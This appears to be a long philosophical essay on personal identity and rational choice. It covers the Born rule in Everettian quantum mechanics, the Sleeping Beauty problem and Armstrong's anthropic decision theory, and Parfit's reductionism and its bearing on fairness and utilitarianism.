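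When the branches have unequal weights, Wallace divides the heavier one. In the olives case, Alice's spin-down successor could make a further measurement with nine equally weighted results and eat her chocolate whatever the result. There would then be ten branches, each with weight 0.1, nine with chocolate and one with olives. Since branches of equal weight must count equally, the chocolate counts for nine-tenths of the total in Alice's decision. If she is indifferent to the extra branching, the chocolate must have counted for nine-tenths before it too.

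Someone who wants to care equally about every branch will object to that step, because the extra measurement matters to her. She gave the chocolate half the total weight when there were two branches, and she will give it nine-tenths when nine of the ten branches contain chocolate. Wallace and Greaves answer that branches have no definite number. In Wallace's illustration, a description of the world on one scale might contain 100 branches, and a finer description of the same world 10,000. Nothing in the physics makes either number correct, and even the ratio of chocolate to olive branches can change with the description. This is a good reason not to count branches, but it doesn't yet give us a reason to add up their weighted values.

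Greaves also doubts that the proof would convince anyone who didn't already accept its conclusion. Deutsch's version assumes that Alice doesn't care how an apparatus measures the spin, and a person who cared about branching would reject this at once. Greaves recommends accepting the Born rule for care as something close to a basic principle, and treating the proof as evidence that the principle is coherent. She compares this to the reductionist's view of self-interest. If we ask why certain physical and psychological relations should make a later person's welfare matter to us, the reductionist may have to say that this is just what self-interest is. That comparison will reassure only people who reject the extreme claim that those relations give us no special reason for concern.

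Wallace's proof also relies on a condition he calls *diachronic consistency*. If Alice's successor in each branch will prefer one way of continuing to another, Alice must now prefer that they continue that way. Hedden would reject any such requirement for the stages of an ordinary life. Wallace defends the condition with his point about conflict between the stages of a life, which he thinks is decisive in a world that branches trillions of times a second.

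### The swimmer and his twin

Price gives the caring measure "two cheers". He prefers it to Saunders's view because he thinks rationality can't require Alice to act on any uncertainty about which successor will be her. She already knows how each of them will fare. Like the dying man who learned he would come back as one of three children, she needs to consider the further question only if she now cares about the answer.

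But Price thinks this also undermines Greaves's position. In Everett's world all the outcomes are real, so an agent can have preferences about how they compare with one another, which she couldn't if only one were going to be real. "Choose the act with the highest weighted sum" is then only one way of ranking whole collections of branches. If Alice already ranks the collections differently, following Deutsch's rule would be irrational given her own preferences.

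Price's main example is a swimmer at Bondi Beach who loses his right leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to replace it with a mirror-image copy of his left leg. He might lose the other leg or die, but the risk is small and seems reasonable to accept. He then learns that the surgeons will make a mirror-image copy of his whole body, remove the copy's good right leg and attach it to him. When his legless twin wakes up in another ward and complains, the staff will show him the consent form on which he accepted the risk of being the one without legs.

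Most people would be less willing to have this operation than to run a small risk of losing both legs. Price is still uncomfortable with it even if he is certain to be the one who gets the leg, or if the twin's ward is in another branch with a very low weight. He concludes that the choice is more like dividing goods among a group than like taking a risk. In a weighted sum, small gains for many can always outweigh a terrible loss for one, and many people reject this trade-off when the gains and losses fall on different people.

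He suggests other rules that Alice might find attractive, such as setting a minimum level of well-being, as Clive could have done. She might also mind unequal good luck less than unequal bad luck, and so buy lottery tickets that cost nearly all her successors a little and make one of them rich. She might even play quantum Russian roulette, which leaves her with fewer surviving successors, all of whom live well.

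Price questions why weight should matter. In ordinary life, the swimmer ignores the version of himself who loses both legs because he is confident that no such person will exist. Price says that assigning something a low probability is close to believing it isn't real, which is what justifies giving it little attention. But in a branching world, the low-weight successor will certainly exist, and his pain will be real. Price can't see why it should help that there is, in Greaves's phrase, less of him.

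This challenge is serious, but the swimmer's case supports it less well than it seems to. The surgeons take a leg from one man and give it to the other, so the twin's loss is the means of the swimmer's gain. Nothing is taken from Alice's spin-up successor, who eats olives because of how the spin came out in her branch, and the other successor would get her chocolate even if there were no olives. Some of our discomfort about the clinic may be an objection to using people, which wouldn't apply to a measurement.

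A rule that protected every successor would also be impossible to follow. On Everett's view, nearly everything physically possible happens in some branch. If Alice crosses the road, a car kills some of her successors, and if she stays at home, the ceiling falls on some of them. Price points out that some of her successors will fail to do whatever she decides to do. So if she ignored weight and considered only which outcomes occur, almost every act would look the same to her. She needs some measure of how much of her future an outcome takes up, and the Born weights are the only natural candidate. This counts against Price's suggestion that she might treat all outcomes as having the same kind of claim on her. But it doesn't show that she must add up the weighted values, since she could instead, for example, refuse any act that puts more than a certain weight of her successors below the minimum.

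Wallace's other conditions would rule out many such policies. Suppose Alice's spin-down successor will have $1,000 whatever happens, and her spin-up successor can choose between $1,000 and $1,100. The spin-up successor will naturally prefer the larger sum. If Alice thinks it unfair for one successor to have more, as some parents think about their children when writing a will, she prefers the smaller sum and violates diachronic consistency. She could avoid the conflict if her spin-up successor shared her concern for fairness and chose the $1,000. But Wallace also requires an agent's preferences to depend only on the physical state of her own branch, and this preference would depend on what the other successor has in hers. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) objects that Wallace never justifies excluding such preferences. The objection seems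 right, because giving up $100 for equality with a woman one can never meet would be odd but not clearly irrational.

### All of them "me"

At a meeting in 2007, Greaves responded to the comparison between Alice's choice and dividing goods among a group. According to Price, she accepted that the choice affects many real people, but thought it more important that they are all Alice.

| Case | How many people receive the benefits and harms | Are they all the person who chooses? |
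|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uncertainty | one | yes |
| Branching | many | yes |
| Dividing goods among a group | many | no |

If the last column is what matters, Alice may treat branching like ordinary uncertainty and add up weighted values as any gambler would. Wallace similarly says he can't see why a future self should be any less him just because he has several.

Price replies that this answer isn't available, because the only "me" who matters to decision theory is the one who is choosing. That is true of the formula, but it doesn't fully answer Greaves's point. She can agree that the formula works for people with no future selves and still think, as most of us do, that identity affects which trade-offs are reasonable. A woman may choose a painful hour at the dentist to save herself a worse one tomorrow, but she may not impose that hour on a stranger for the same purpose.

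A better reply is that we allow people to make such trades within their own lives partly because the person who makes the sacrifice later enjoys the benefit. A woman who saves for a pension goes without a holiday and is then comfortable at seventy. Alice's spin-up successor eats the olives and never gets any chocolate, and it doesn't help her that someone else with the same past does. In this respect the two successors are like two people. On the other hand, each remembers agreeing to the bet, and neither can complain that Alice favoured the other out of partiality, since Alice stood in the same psychological relation to both.

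The grandmother who left her grandson either bonds or shares provides another test. In Everett's world, the shares will succeed in some branches and fail in others. She will be dead in all of them, and the money will go to her grandson's successors. If a weighted sum were reasonable only when every recipient is the person choosing, she would have to treat these boys as a group of separate people, while an investor buying the same shares for himself could use the weighted sum, which is hard to believe. Greaves could say instead that the weighted sum is justified because the boys are all successors of one boy, and she does allow the relation that matters to hold between whole branches, not just between people. But her answer would then leave out the first person, as Price said it should, and rely on the more general claim that having the same past makes people's gains and losses easier to trade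 against one another.

The theories of what to aim at also differ here. A present-aim theorist can accept either the Born weights or Price's minimum. A self-interest theorist has the same trouble as with Clive. She could use Greaves's measure to get an answer, but only if a branch's weight affects how much of a life is Alice's. An impartial theorist can ignore Alice's identity, but everyone else branches too, so she must still decide whether a stranger's suffering in a low-weight branch counts for less than the same suffering in a high-weight one.

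### Probability by postulate

The dispute was still open when *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) listed both probability and personal identity across branches among the concerns about Everett's view. The argument has shifted from what Alice should do to whether branch weights can be probabilities at all. Physicists accept quantum mechanics because experimental results fit the Born rule. If every series of results occurs in some branch, it isn't obvious why the series we have seen should count as evidence.

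Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that the Born rule can't be derived from Everett's view. They compare the branches to a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. There is no 43% probability until someone picks a marble at random, and nothing picks a branch. Adding the Born rule as an axiom wouldn't help, in their view, because branches aren't part of the basic physics. It would be like deriving the existence of chairs from chemistry and then adding an axiom that chairs are yellow. They also reject the attempt to derive the rule from principles of rational choice, since no deductive argument can reach a conclusion about probability from premises that don't involve probability.

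Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, defends the axiom. In his analogy, a dealer shuffles four aces and gives one to each of four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but the probability that a particular player will get it is a quarter. Similarly, Baxter says, both spin results are certain to occur, and the probabilities concern which result each of Alice's successors will find in her own record. He admits that the players are different people before the deal, whereas Alice is one person with two successors, but he thinks this makes no difference to the probabilities. He invents a pronoun for her situation, "we-I", which refers separately to each successor. He doesn't claim to derive the Born rule, and points out that theories with collapse have to postulate it too.

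The postulate does affect what counts as evidence. Suppose Alice makes 100 measurements, each with weight 0.1 for up and 0.9 for down. Fewer than one in a trillion of the possible series of results contain between 85 and 95 downs, but those series have about 94% of the total weight. If she counts each series equally, she should be astonished by the results that quantum mechanics predicts, whereas she should expect them if she uses the Born weights.

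Baxter draws on both sides of the older debate, agreeing with Greaves that Alice knows both results will occur and with Saunders that she can assign them probabilities before she looks. He also thinks this requires no further theory of personal identity. That may be true of predicting results, but choosing is different. Price could grant that the olives have a probability of 0.1 in Baxter's sense and still ask why Alice should give so little weight to a woman who will certainly exist and have to eat them. Baxter doesn't try to answer this because he sets questions of rational action aside.

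Other recent attempts to explain the Born rule leave the same gap. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) tries to derive the rule from the structure of the physical world by treating an outcome's probability as the fraction of the available wave function in which it occurs. But it then adds a separate claim about rationality, that an observer should match her uncertainty about her own location to that fraction.

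Wallace includes Price among those who judge Everett's view by philosophical principles they already held, and says that if our best physics conflicts with such principles, we should usually revise the principles. This is good advice about the nature of identity or probability, where physics has overturned common sense before. It is less persuasive as a reply to Price's main objection, which doesn't depend on Everett's view being false. Price asks what Alice may reasonably care about if the view is true. She could accept every equation in the theory, and agree that the branch with the olives has a weight of 0.1, without learning from the physics how much the woman in that branch should matter to her.

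## Sleeping Beauty and her copies: how the boundary of the self changes a bet

Alice knows before her measurement that every result will have a successor to see it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which became well known after Adam Elga wrote about it in 2000, an agent has to decide without knowing how many times she is making the same decision. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin fell heads, the experiment ends there. If it fell tails, they use a drug to erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the rules, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin fell heads?

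Halfers say that when Beauty wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and waking gives her no new information. She knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. Thirders say the probability should be 1/3. She might be awake on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails or on Tuesday after tails. Each of these wakings had a 50% chance of happening and they all feel the same, so thirders think she should consider them equally likely. Repeating the experiment many times doesn't settle the dispute. If Beauty guesses tails every time she wakes, about two-thirds of her guesses will be right, but she will be right in only about half of the experiments.

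In a variant by Nick Bostrom, nobody exists at the start. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asks what these people should do rather than what they should believe about the coin.

### The price of a ticket

Each person the machine creates can pay £*x* for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Armstrong assumes every pound is worth the same to her. Identical people in identical rooms will make the same choice, so after tails either both buy or neither does.

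Suppose she values the total gain of all the copies. If the coin fell heads, one person loses *x*. If it fell tails, two people each gain 1 − *x*. The expected value of buying is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

which is at least 0 when *x* is at most 2/3, so she should pay up to about 67p. If she values the copies' average gain instead, tails is worth only 1 − *x* to her, and the calculation becomes

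$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - x$$

so she should pay no more than 50p. She bets like a thirder if she cares about the total and like a halfer if she cares about the average, but the only probability in either calculation is the coin's 1/2.

Her choices therefore don't reveal what she believes. A thirder who considers only her own ticket values it at (1/3)(−*x*) + (2/3)(1 − *x*), so she will pay up to 2/3. A halfer who considers both copies' tickets will also pay up to 2/3. But a thirder who considers both tickets will pay up to 4/5, because she counts the second copy twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the winnings.

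Armstrong defends the method with three principles. The first is that an earlier version of an agent would never give anything up to change what a later version with the same preferences will do. If Beauty cares on Sunday about her total winnings, she wants to buy at any price below 2/3 each time she wakes, so she should do that when she wakes. Armstrong notes that Wallace's proof of the Born rule uses a similar condition. This principle doesn't apply to Parfit's Russian, because his preferences change. The machine's copies have no earlier version, so Armstrong adds that they should decide as they would if the machine had copied them from a Beauty who already existed.

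Neither principle helps with selfish copies, whose preferences differ because each wants money only for herself. For them, Armstrong relies on a further principle that agents should choose the same way in two decision problems if both involve the same possible worlds, linked choices and utilities.

### Two kinds of selfishness

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, argued that a selfish copy should pay up to 1/2 for the bet, because if she pays *x*, she loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* after tails, just as someone who cares about the average does.

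A writer called Beluga disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. In Beluga's example, each of two cells contains a gnome before the coin toss, and the gnome adopts the goals of anyone who appears in its cell. The chance that someone appears in a given cell is 100% after tails but only 50% after heads. A gnome who sees a person should therefore be two-thirds sure of tails and advise her to pay up to 2/3. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish person to reject this advice. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) similarly uses an outsider to argue about belief. A visitor called Prince Probability meets a Beauty in one of two laboratories and gives heads a probability of 1/3, and the paper concludes that she should agree.

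Armstrong first objected that adding gnomes might change the problem, but then traced the disagreement to possible worlds in which the selfish person doesn't exist. The revised version of the paper names the two copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After heads the machine creates only one of them, and each has an equal chance. If everyone who exists buys a ticket, the results are worth this much to Beauty:

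| World | Probability | Cares about the total | Cares about the average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest acceptable price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

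After tails, neither kind of selfish Beauty cares about Snow White's ticket. They differ only about the world in which Snow White exists alone. If Beauty identifies herself with a particular body, that world doesn't contain her, and she doesn't mind if Snow White loses money there. To her, buying is worth (1/4)(−*x*) + (1/2)(1 − *x*), or 1/2 − 3*x*/4. This is half its value to someone who cares about the total. Halving every utility never changes a choice, so she also pays up to 2/3.

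If Beauty identifies herself with a certain psychology, a heads world with only Snow White in it is as good to her as one with only Beauty, because Snow White has the same mind. Beauty then counts a loss of *x* in both heads worlds. This gives her the same figures as someone who cares about the average, so she pays no more than 1/2.

The gap widens with the number of copies. Bostrom imagines a philosopher who is certain, without any experiment, that the universe is enormous, because an enormous universe would contain more people like him. Suppose a small universe would contain one such philosopher and a large one a trillion. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher should bet on the large universe only at even odds, while one who cares about everyone's total winnings should accept odds of a trillion to one, since a trillion people would win. But the even-odds limit applies only to psychological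 selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher would also accept trillion-to-one odds, because he almost certainly wouldn't exist in a small universe to lose the bet.

The names of the two kinds of selfishness are slightly misleading, because the price of the ticket depends on who would have existed if the coin had fallen the other way, not on who survives from one day to the next. No memories or intentions carry over between Beauty and a Snow White who might have existed in her place, so someone who accepts Parfit's account of psychological continuity could still pay 2/3. Lewis's counterpart theory fits the price of 1/2 better, if being exactly like Beauty is enough to make Snow White her counterpart.

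Armstrong treats the two kinds of selfishness as definitions, to avoid disputes about identity. He thinks we should start from what an agent values and derive a useful concept of identity from that. If he is right, there is no further question of which Beauty is *really* selfish. Both behave like ordinary selfish people in a world without copies, so nobody has to choose between the two patterns in ordinary life.

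### A waking that Beauty will not remember

In the original problem, Beauty is one woman with one bank account. If she pays 60p each time she wakes, she ends up 80p richer after tails and 60p poorer after heads. She should therefore pay up to two-thirds of a pound for each ticket, and it doesn't matter that she will forget buying one of them.

Forgetting can affect how she should bet if the stakes are something other than money. Armstrong supposes that she takes her winnings and losses in chocolate, which she eats at once, and that she values only the memory of the pleasure. A week after the experiment she will remember only one waking, even if there were two. The chocolate she has forgotten adds nothing, so she should bet as if she cared about the average and pay no more than 1/2.

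She might also care only about the waking she is in, and not at all about one that she won't remember or that won't remember her. Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty are then like two selfish copies, and her price again depends on what she thinks about heads. If she counts whichever waking takes place after heads as hers, she will pay up to 1/2. If she cares only about this particular waking, she has to allow that it may be Tuesday's, which wouldn't have happened after heads and so couldn't have cost her anything. Giving equal weight to the two possibilities, she values the ticket at

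$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(-x)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{3}{4}x$$

and her price is 2/3 again. Indifference to forgotten wakings therefore isn't enough to determine what she should pay.

Few people would be so indifferent if each waking involved an hour of agony rather than chocolate. Most of us would want one waking rather than two, although we would remember only one hour either way. But Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that practical rationality doesn't require this preference. When several people can't tell which of them they are, the odds they accept only reflect how much they care about each one's winnings, as Greaves's caring measure does for branches. Adlam thinks the same is true when the "people" are stages of one life.

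In one of Adlam's examples, five copies of a woman spend a year in a coma. Each has one of the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and receives food in proportion to it. On waking, before they can tell how heavy they are, they all have to bet on their own number. They should bet on 1 if they want as many of them as possible to win. But if they care about each copy in proportion to her weight, and the copy with the 10 weighs more than the two copies with a 1 combined, they should bet on 10. Nothing they could discover about the experiment would show that either aim was right.

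Adlam doesn't apply the argument directly to Beauty, who is unsure about the coin as well as the day. How the coin fell is an ordinary fact about the world, and Adlam accepts that there can be a right degree of confidence in such facts.

### Selfish agents and agents with no future

A Beauty who cares only about her present waking seems close to having no future self. Armstrong says that even a selfish agent must value a sufficiently close future version of itself, because otherwise it "cannot be said to reach decisions, or even to be an agent".

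This is not true of all agents. Price's short-lived creatures and the dying grandmother make real choices, though they have no later selves to value. Some of the agents in Armstrong's paper don't need later selves either. One version of Beauty wants money only to pay for hugging sick orphans. She should pay up to 2/3 for the ticket, because after tails two sets of winnings go to the orphans. She can work this out even if she will die right after buying it.

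The remark is more plausible if it applies only to agents who are entirely selfish. The ticket pays out after Beauty buys it. If she cares only about herself, and no later person counts as her, every outcome is equally good for her and she has no reason to buy or refuse the ticket. She would also violate one of Savage's more technical conditions, which requires an agent to prefer at least one act to another. So an agent needs a future self only if she is entirely selfish.

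Even a Beauty who cares only about the present waking has something to choose for, as long as she will still be awake to eat the chocolate. Armstrong's remark doesn't require her to care about Tuesday.

### Room numbers and linked choices

Wei Dai, who had proposed a similar approach to such puzzles in 2001, objected to Armstrong's early claim that selfish copies should pay 1/2. Suppose the machine uses Room 1 after heads and both rooms after tails, and then tells a copy that she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket that pays £1 on *heads*. Armstrong replied that before she knows her room, she would commit herself to paying up to 2/3 for this ticket if she turned out to be in Room 1. After tails there would be a 50% chance that she was in Room 2 and didn't have to pay, so the commitment is worth

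$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\tfrac{x}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{4}x$$

Once Sleeping Beauty knows she is in Room 1, she cares only about the person there and will pay no more than 1/2 for the bet. Armstrong explains that telling a selfish person where she is changes her preferences as well as her information. Somebody may be able to exploit her unless she sticks to her commitment.

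Wei Dai then described a case without any copies. Someone tosses a coin in private, tells 99 strangers how it fell and tells a hundredth the opposite. If you are one of the hundred and hear "heads", you should surely pay up to 99p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. But suppose you average over everyone who heard "heads", since any of them might be you. At a price of £*x*, the average gain is £(1 − *x*) if the coin fell heads and the average loss is £*x* if it fell tails, so you will pay at most 50p. Armstrong answered that you must also allow for being far more likely to hear "heads" if the coin fell heads. This is clearly right, but the gnome makes the same kind of allowance when it sees a person in its cell. The revised paper avoids the difficulty for strangers, who are different people from you on either account of the self. With a hundred exact copies, a psychologically selfish agent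 would still have to decide whose gains to average.

Causal decision theorists object that an agent should consider only what her act will cause, and Beauty's purchase doesn't cause Snow White's. Armstrong's linked choices seem to presuppose the rival evidential theory, which also considers what an act indicates. Armstrong answers that even causal theorists would want other agents, including their own future copies, to follow the rule about linked choices, and that we can think of the rule as a deal that benefits everyone who accepts it.

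A causal theorist can often reach the same price without the deal. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that when the payoffs from separate wakings add up, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her total expected winnings, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) look for beliefs that would lead causal decision theory, more generally, to recommend the policy an agent would have chosen in advance. They prove that it can do so under certain conditions.

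Armstrong extends the theory to agents who aren't identical. They can adopt any belief about how their choices match, as long as it will come true if they all adopt it. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of valuing the ticket at an extra 5p because of its colour. If the copies care about the total, they can still count on choosing alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. But agents who want different things also need a fair way to divide the gains from cooperating, which Armstrong doesn't provide.

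### Betting and believing

A thirder who counts the bets from both awakenings can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In a case by Rachael Briggs, with figures chosen here for simplicity, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins £17 on heads and loses £14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses £19 on heads and wins £6 on tails. Sunday's bet has an expected value of £1.50. On waking, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and that tails would win her £6 twice, so she values the second bet at (1/3)(−19) + (2/3)(12), or about £1.67. If she takes every bet, she loses £2 whether the coin lands heads or tails. By Armstrong's method, the second bet is worth (1/2)(−19) + (1/2)(12), or −£3.50, so she refuses it.

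*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the thirder who takes these bets. If Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, she would rule out the second bet. If she couldn't, she should do what is best given her beliefs when she wakes, regardless of the plan she would have preferred on Sunday. Hedden would presumably agree. But Beauty wants the same thing on Sunday and on Monday, more money in the same account, so Armstrong's first principle is hard to give up here. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) avoids the conflict by changing her aim. If she maximises the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected winnings, the bets she would choose on Sunday agree with those she makes on waking, and nobody can guarantee that she loses.

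*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also objects to choosing beliefs for the sake of the bets they produce. The probability Beauty gives to heads shouldn't depend on whether she cares about her other wakings. Armstrong can accept this, because his theory adjusts only her choices and doesn't assign her any probability of being in one waking or another. But a Beauty who isn't betting may still wonder how the coin fell, and knowing what she cares about won't help her answer that.

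## One life or two: when identity matters to impartial choice

In Armstrong's ticket case, someone who cares about everyone's total winnings pays the same price whether she identifies herself with a body or with a psychology. Likewise, the simplest impartial theory, which ranks outcomes by everyone's total well-being, needs no account of personal identity, but theories that also take into account how well-being is distributed do need one.

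Suppose the director of a charity can fund one of two treatments. The first produces 16 units of well-being in one place and none in another, and the second produces 7 in each. The places may be two people or the two halves of one person's life. If she simply adds up the units, she prefers the first treatment, by 16 to 14, and doesn't need to know which case she faces.

She might instead think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit defended such a view, which Chappell describes as a modest revision of utilitarianism. The director could apply it by valuing each amount at its square root, as the dying man could do with the children's happiness, but she would then have to decide what to take the square root of.

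| How the director decides | 16 and 0 | 7 and 7 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the units | 16 | 14 | 16 and 0 |
| Square roots, two people | √16 + √0 = 4 | √7 + √7 = 5.29 | 7 and 7 |
| Square roots, one life, comparing whole lives | √(16 + 0) = 4 | √(7 + 7) = 3.74 | 16 and 0 |
| Square roots, one life, comparing person-stages | √16 + √0 = 4 | √7 + √7 = 5.29 | 7 and 7 |

If we replace the 16 with other numbers, a director who compares whole lives prefers the unequal treatment for one person when its benefit is more than 14, but for two people only when it is more than 28. Between 14 and 28, she can't choose until she knows whether she is dealing with one life or two.

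### The separateness of persons

The *separateness of persons* is philosophers' term for the fact that we are different people, each with our own life. John Rawls based an objection to utilitarianism on it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this rule from a single life to a whole society. He concluded, in a sentence that Parfit quotes, that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". David Gauthier said that anyone who maximises the total for mankind must suppose that mankind is a "super-person". On this view, a director who chooses 16 and 0 for two people is treating them as two halves of one life.

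Parfit suggests that utilitarians may think each person's life is less unified than most of us assume, so that it matters less where benefits and burdens fall. They need not think that separate people are joined together.

Gauthier's objection assumes that we may add up benefits within a life only because it is one life. Parfit gives the example of doctors who must choose an operation for an unconscious patient. They are right to choose the one that causes the least total suffering, even if it all comes in one short period, and nobody thinks this is unfair to the patient as they are during that period. The unity of the patient's life could explain this, but a utilitarian can explain it more simply by saying that less suffering is better than more. If the simpler explanation is correct, we can also add up benefits across different lives without imagining a super-person.

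### More scope and less weight

In a case called *The Child's Burden*, Parfit asks whether we may impose a hardship on a child too young to understand why. The hardship will lead to a greater benefit, either for the same child as an adult or for his younger brother. Utilitarians think it makes no difference who benefits. Most other people think that if the child himself will benefit, the hardship is at least not unfair.

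This answer is easier to defend if identity is a further fact, because the grown man is then fully the child who suffered. A reductionist will say that few memories or aims connect the two, and that the child may not care at all about the man. The reductionist may conclude that it is unfair to burden the child for the man's sake, much as it would be unfair to burden him for his brother's sake. Parfit describes this as giving principles of fairness a wider *scope*, so that they apply within lives as well as between them. Chappell points out that there may then be more unfairness in the world than we thought.

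A director who accepts this will compare person-stages and choose 7 and 7 even for one person. She could also take a position in between, such as averaging the results of comparing lives and stages, giving more weight to lives if the two halves are closely connected. She would then choose 16 and 0 only if the comparison of lives had more than about 83% of the weight. In either case, her reductionism leads her away from utilitarianism.

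But Parfit thinks that reductionism also supports giving fairness less *weight*. Suppose we can help only one of two patients. Anna would gain more from our help, but Boris has suffered more in the past. Someone who cares about equality may decide to help Boris. Now suppose we can help only one of two countries, and the one that would gain less suffered more several centuries ago. Most of us wouldn't allow more suffering today to make the two countries' histories more equal, because we care about the citizens and not about each country's total suffering over the centuries. A reductionist, who already compares people to nations, may likewise decide to relieve as much suffering as possible, regardless of whose life it occurs in.

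Parfit also distinguishes two claims that critics of utilitarianism often combine. A benefit to a stranger clearly doesn't *compensate* me for a burden, but it doesn't follow that the benefit can't morally *outweigh* the burden and make it right to impose. Compensation requires the same person to have both the burden and the benefit, whereas outweighing requires only that the benefit be greater. Many people who reject outweighing seem to be thinking of compensation.

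We can put both changes into the director's calculation. Taking a square root means raising a number to the power of 0.5. The closer the power is to 1, the less weight fairness has, and with a power of 1 the director simply adds up units. Suppose she is a reductionist who compares person-stages. With a power of 0.7, she prefers 7 and 7 by 7.81 to 6.96. With a power of 0.9, she prefers 16 and 0 by 12.13 to 11.52. Her preference switches at a power of about 0.84. So even if reductionism makes fairness less important, she will agree with the utilitarians only if it makes fairness much less important.

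### How much this helps utilitarians

Thomas Nagel denied that reductionism affects the weight of fairness. In a passage Parfit quotes, Nagel says we can care about equality as long as we can tell two people's experiences apart at a single time, and that a theory of identity over time only determines the size of the units we should compare. Parfit replies that a change in our view of the facts often makes it reasonable to give a principle a different weight, and that if this can't happen here, somebody needs to show why.

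Parfit argues that the separateness of persons is just the denial that we are all the same person, so if identity involves less than we thought, separateness does too. But reductionism weakens the unity of a life *over time*. Two patients in neighbouring beds remain just as separate, since each still feels only one of the two pains. Parfit gets more support from his claim that we could describe everything that happens by mentioning only experiences and the relations between them, without mentioning people at all. If that is right, we might reasonably care more about the experiences and less about who has them, though we might also care about how they are grouped.

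Another of Parfit's arguments would reduce the units to single moments. Suppose that Brown has lived in luxury for years before surgeons divide him into Lefty and Righty, and that he has a soul, which goes to Righty. Both men then get less than a fair share of everything. Righty can't complain, because he had more than his share before the operation. Lefty remembers the luxury but never enjoyed it, so one could argue that his memories don't compensate him. If there are no souls or other further facts, each of us has the same relation to our past as Lefty has to Brown's. One could then conclude that no later benefit compensates anyone for an earlier burden. The only compensation would be simultaneous, as when a climber enjoys the view while a freezing wind hurts her face.

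Parfit thinks this conclusion is defensible but can also be reasonably rejected. If we accept it and care about equality, we should improve the worst moments that anyone experiences, regardless of how the rest of the person's life has gone. This is close to *negative utilitarianism*, which puts relieving suffering ahead of promoting happiness. But Parfit also reports Vinit Haksar's suggestion that suffering is less terrible if no lasting individual has to endure all of it. If a month of pain is only a series of painful moments that nobody bears as a whole, we have one less reason to give its relief special priority. The pain is still worse in practice for a patient who knows that it will last a month.

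Susan Wolf argues that none of these changes follow from reductionism. Harris (2018), in *Altruism in the charnel ground*, explains that for Wolf, people matter for practical reasons, whatever they consist in. If parents cared only about closely connected stages, they would care little about the adults their small children will become. Much of the value of a marriage also depends on two people caring about each other as they both change. Harris thinks that if Wolf is right, reductionists should worry as much as anyone else about taking from one person to give to another.

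Wolf gives good reason to compare units longer than a moment, but it is less clear that these must be whole lives. *The Failure of Kantian Replies to Parfit* (Anomaly 2008) makes this objection to Christine Korsgaard, who also argues that our projects and friendships require us to think of ourselves as lasting. A rewarding project may take a few weeks, and a good friendship may end after a few years. Anomaly also corrects readers who think that Parfit tried to derive utilitarianism from reductionism. Parfit concludes that utilitarianism is more plausible than it would be if identity were a further fact. He still finds it implausible for even a reductionist to give fairness no weight.

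### From one's own pain to everyone's

An egoist, who cares only about herself, may think she can ignore this argument about fairness. Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, but he took her position seriously. Dufner (2011), in *Subjective Prudential Value*, quotes him as saying that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he couldn't see how to prove that a rational person must ignore it. But in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick also challenged egoists who agree with Hume that there is no permanent "I" but only a connected series of feelings. He asked why one part of this series should be more concerned about another part than about any other series.

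The egoist needs to explain why she should care about next year's pain as much as today's. Her natural answer is that it will hurt just as much. Chappell reports Parfit's reply that a stranger's pain hurts just as much. An appeal to how pain feels therefore gives her a reason to prevent everyone's pain. If she appeals instead to next year's pain being hers, she has to explain what this amounts to when there is no permanent self.

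Shantideva, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to the late seventh to mid-eighth centuries, had made a similar argument about eleven centuries earlier. In the eighth chapter of his poem on the path to awakening, he starts from the fact that other people dislike suffering as much as he does, and asks what is so special about him that he should protect only himself. The obvious answer is that his own suffering belongs to him. A Tibetan commentary published by the Tsadra Foundation explains that a person's hand and foot belong to one collection, and his youth and old age to one series, whereas two different people are unconnected.

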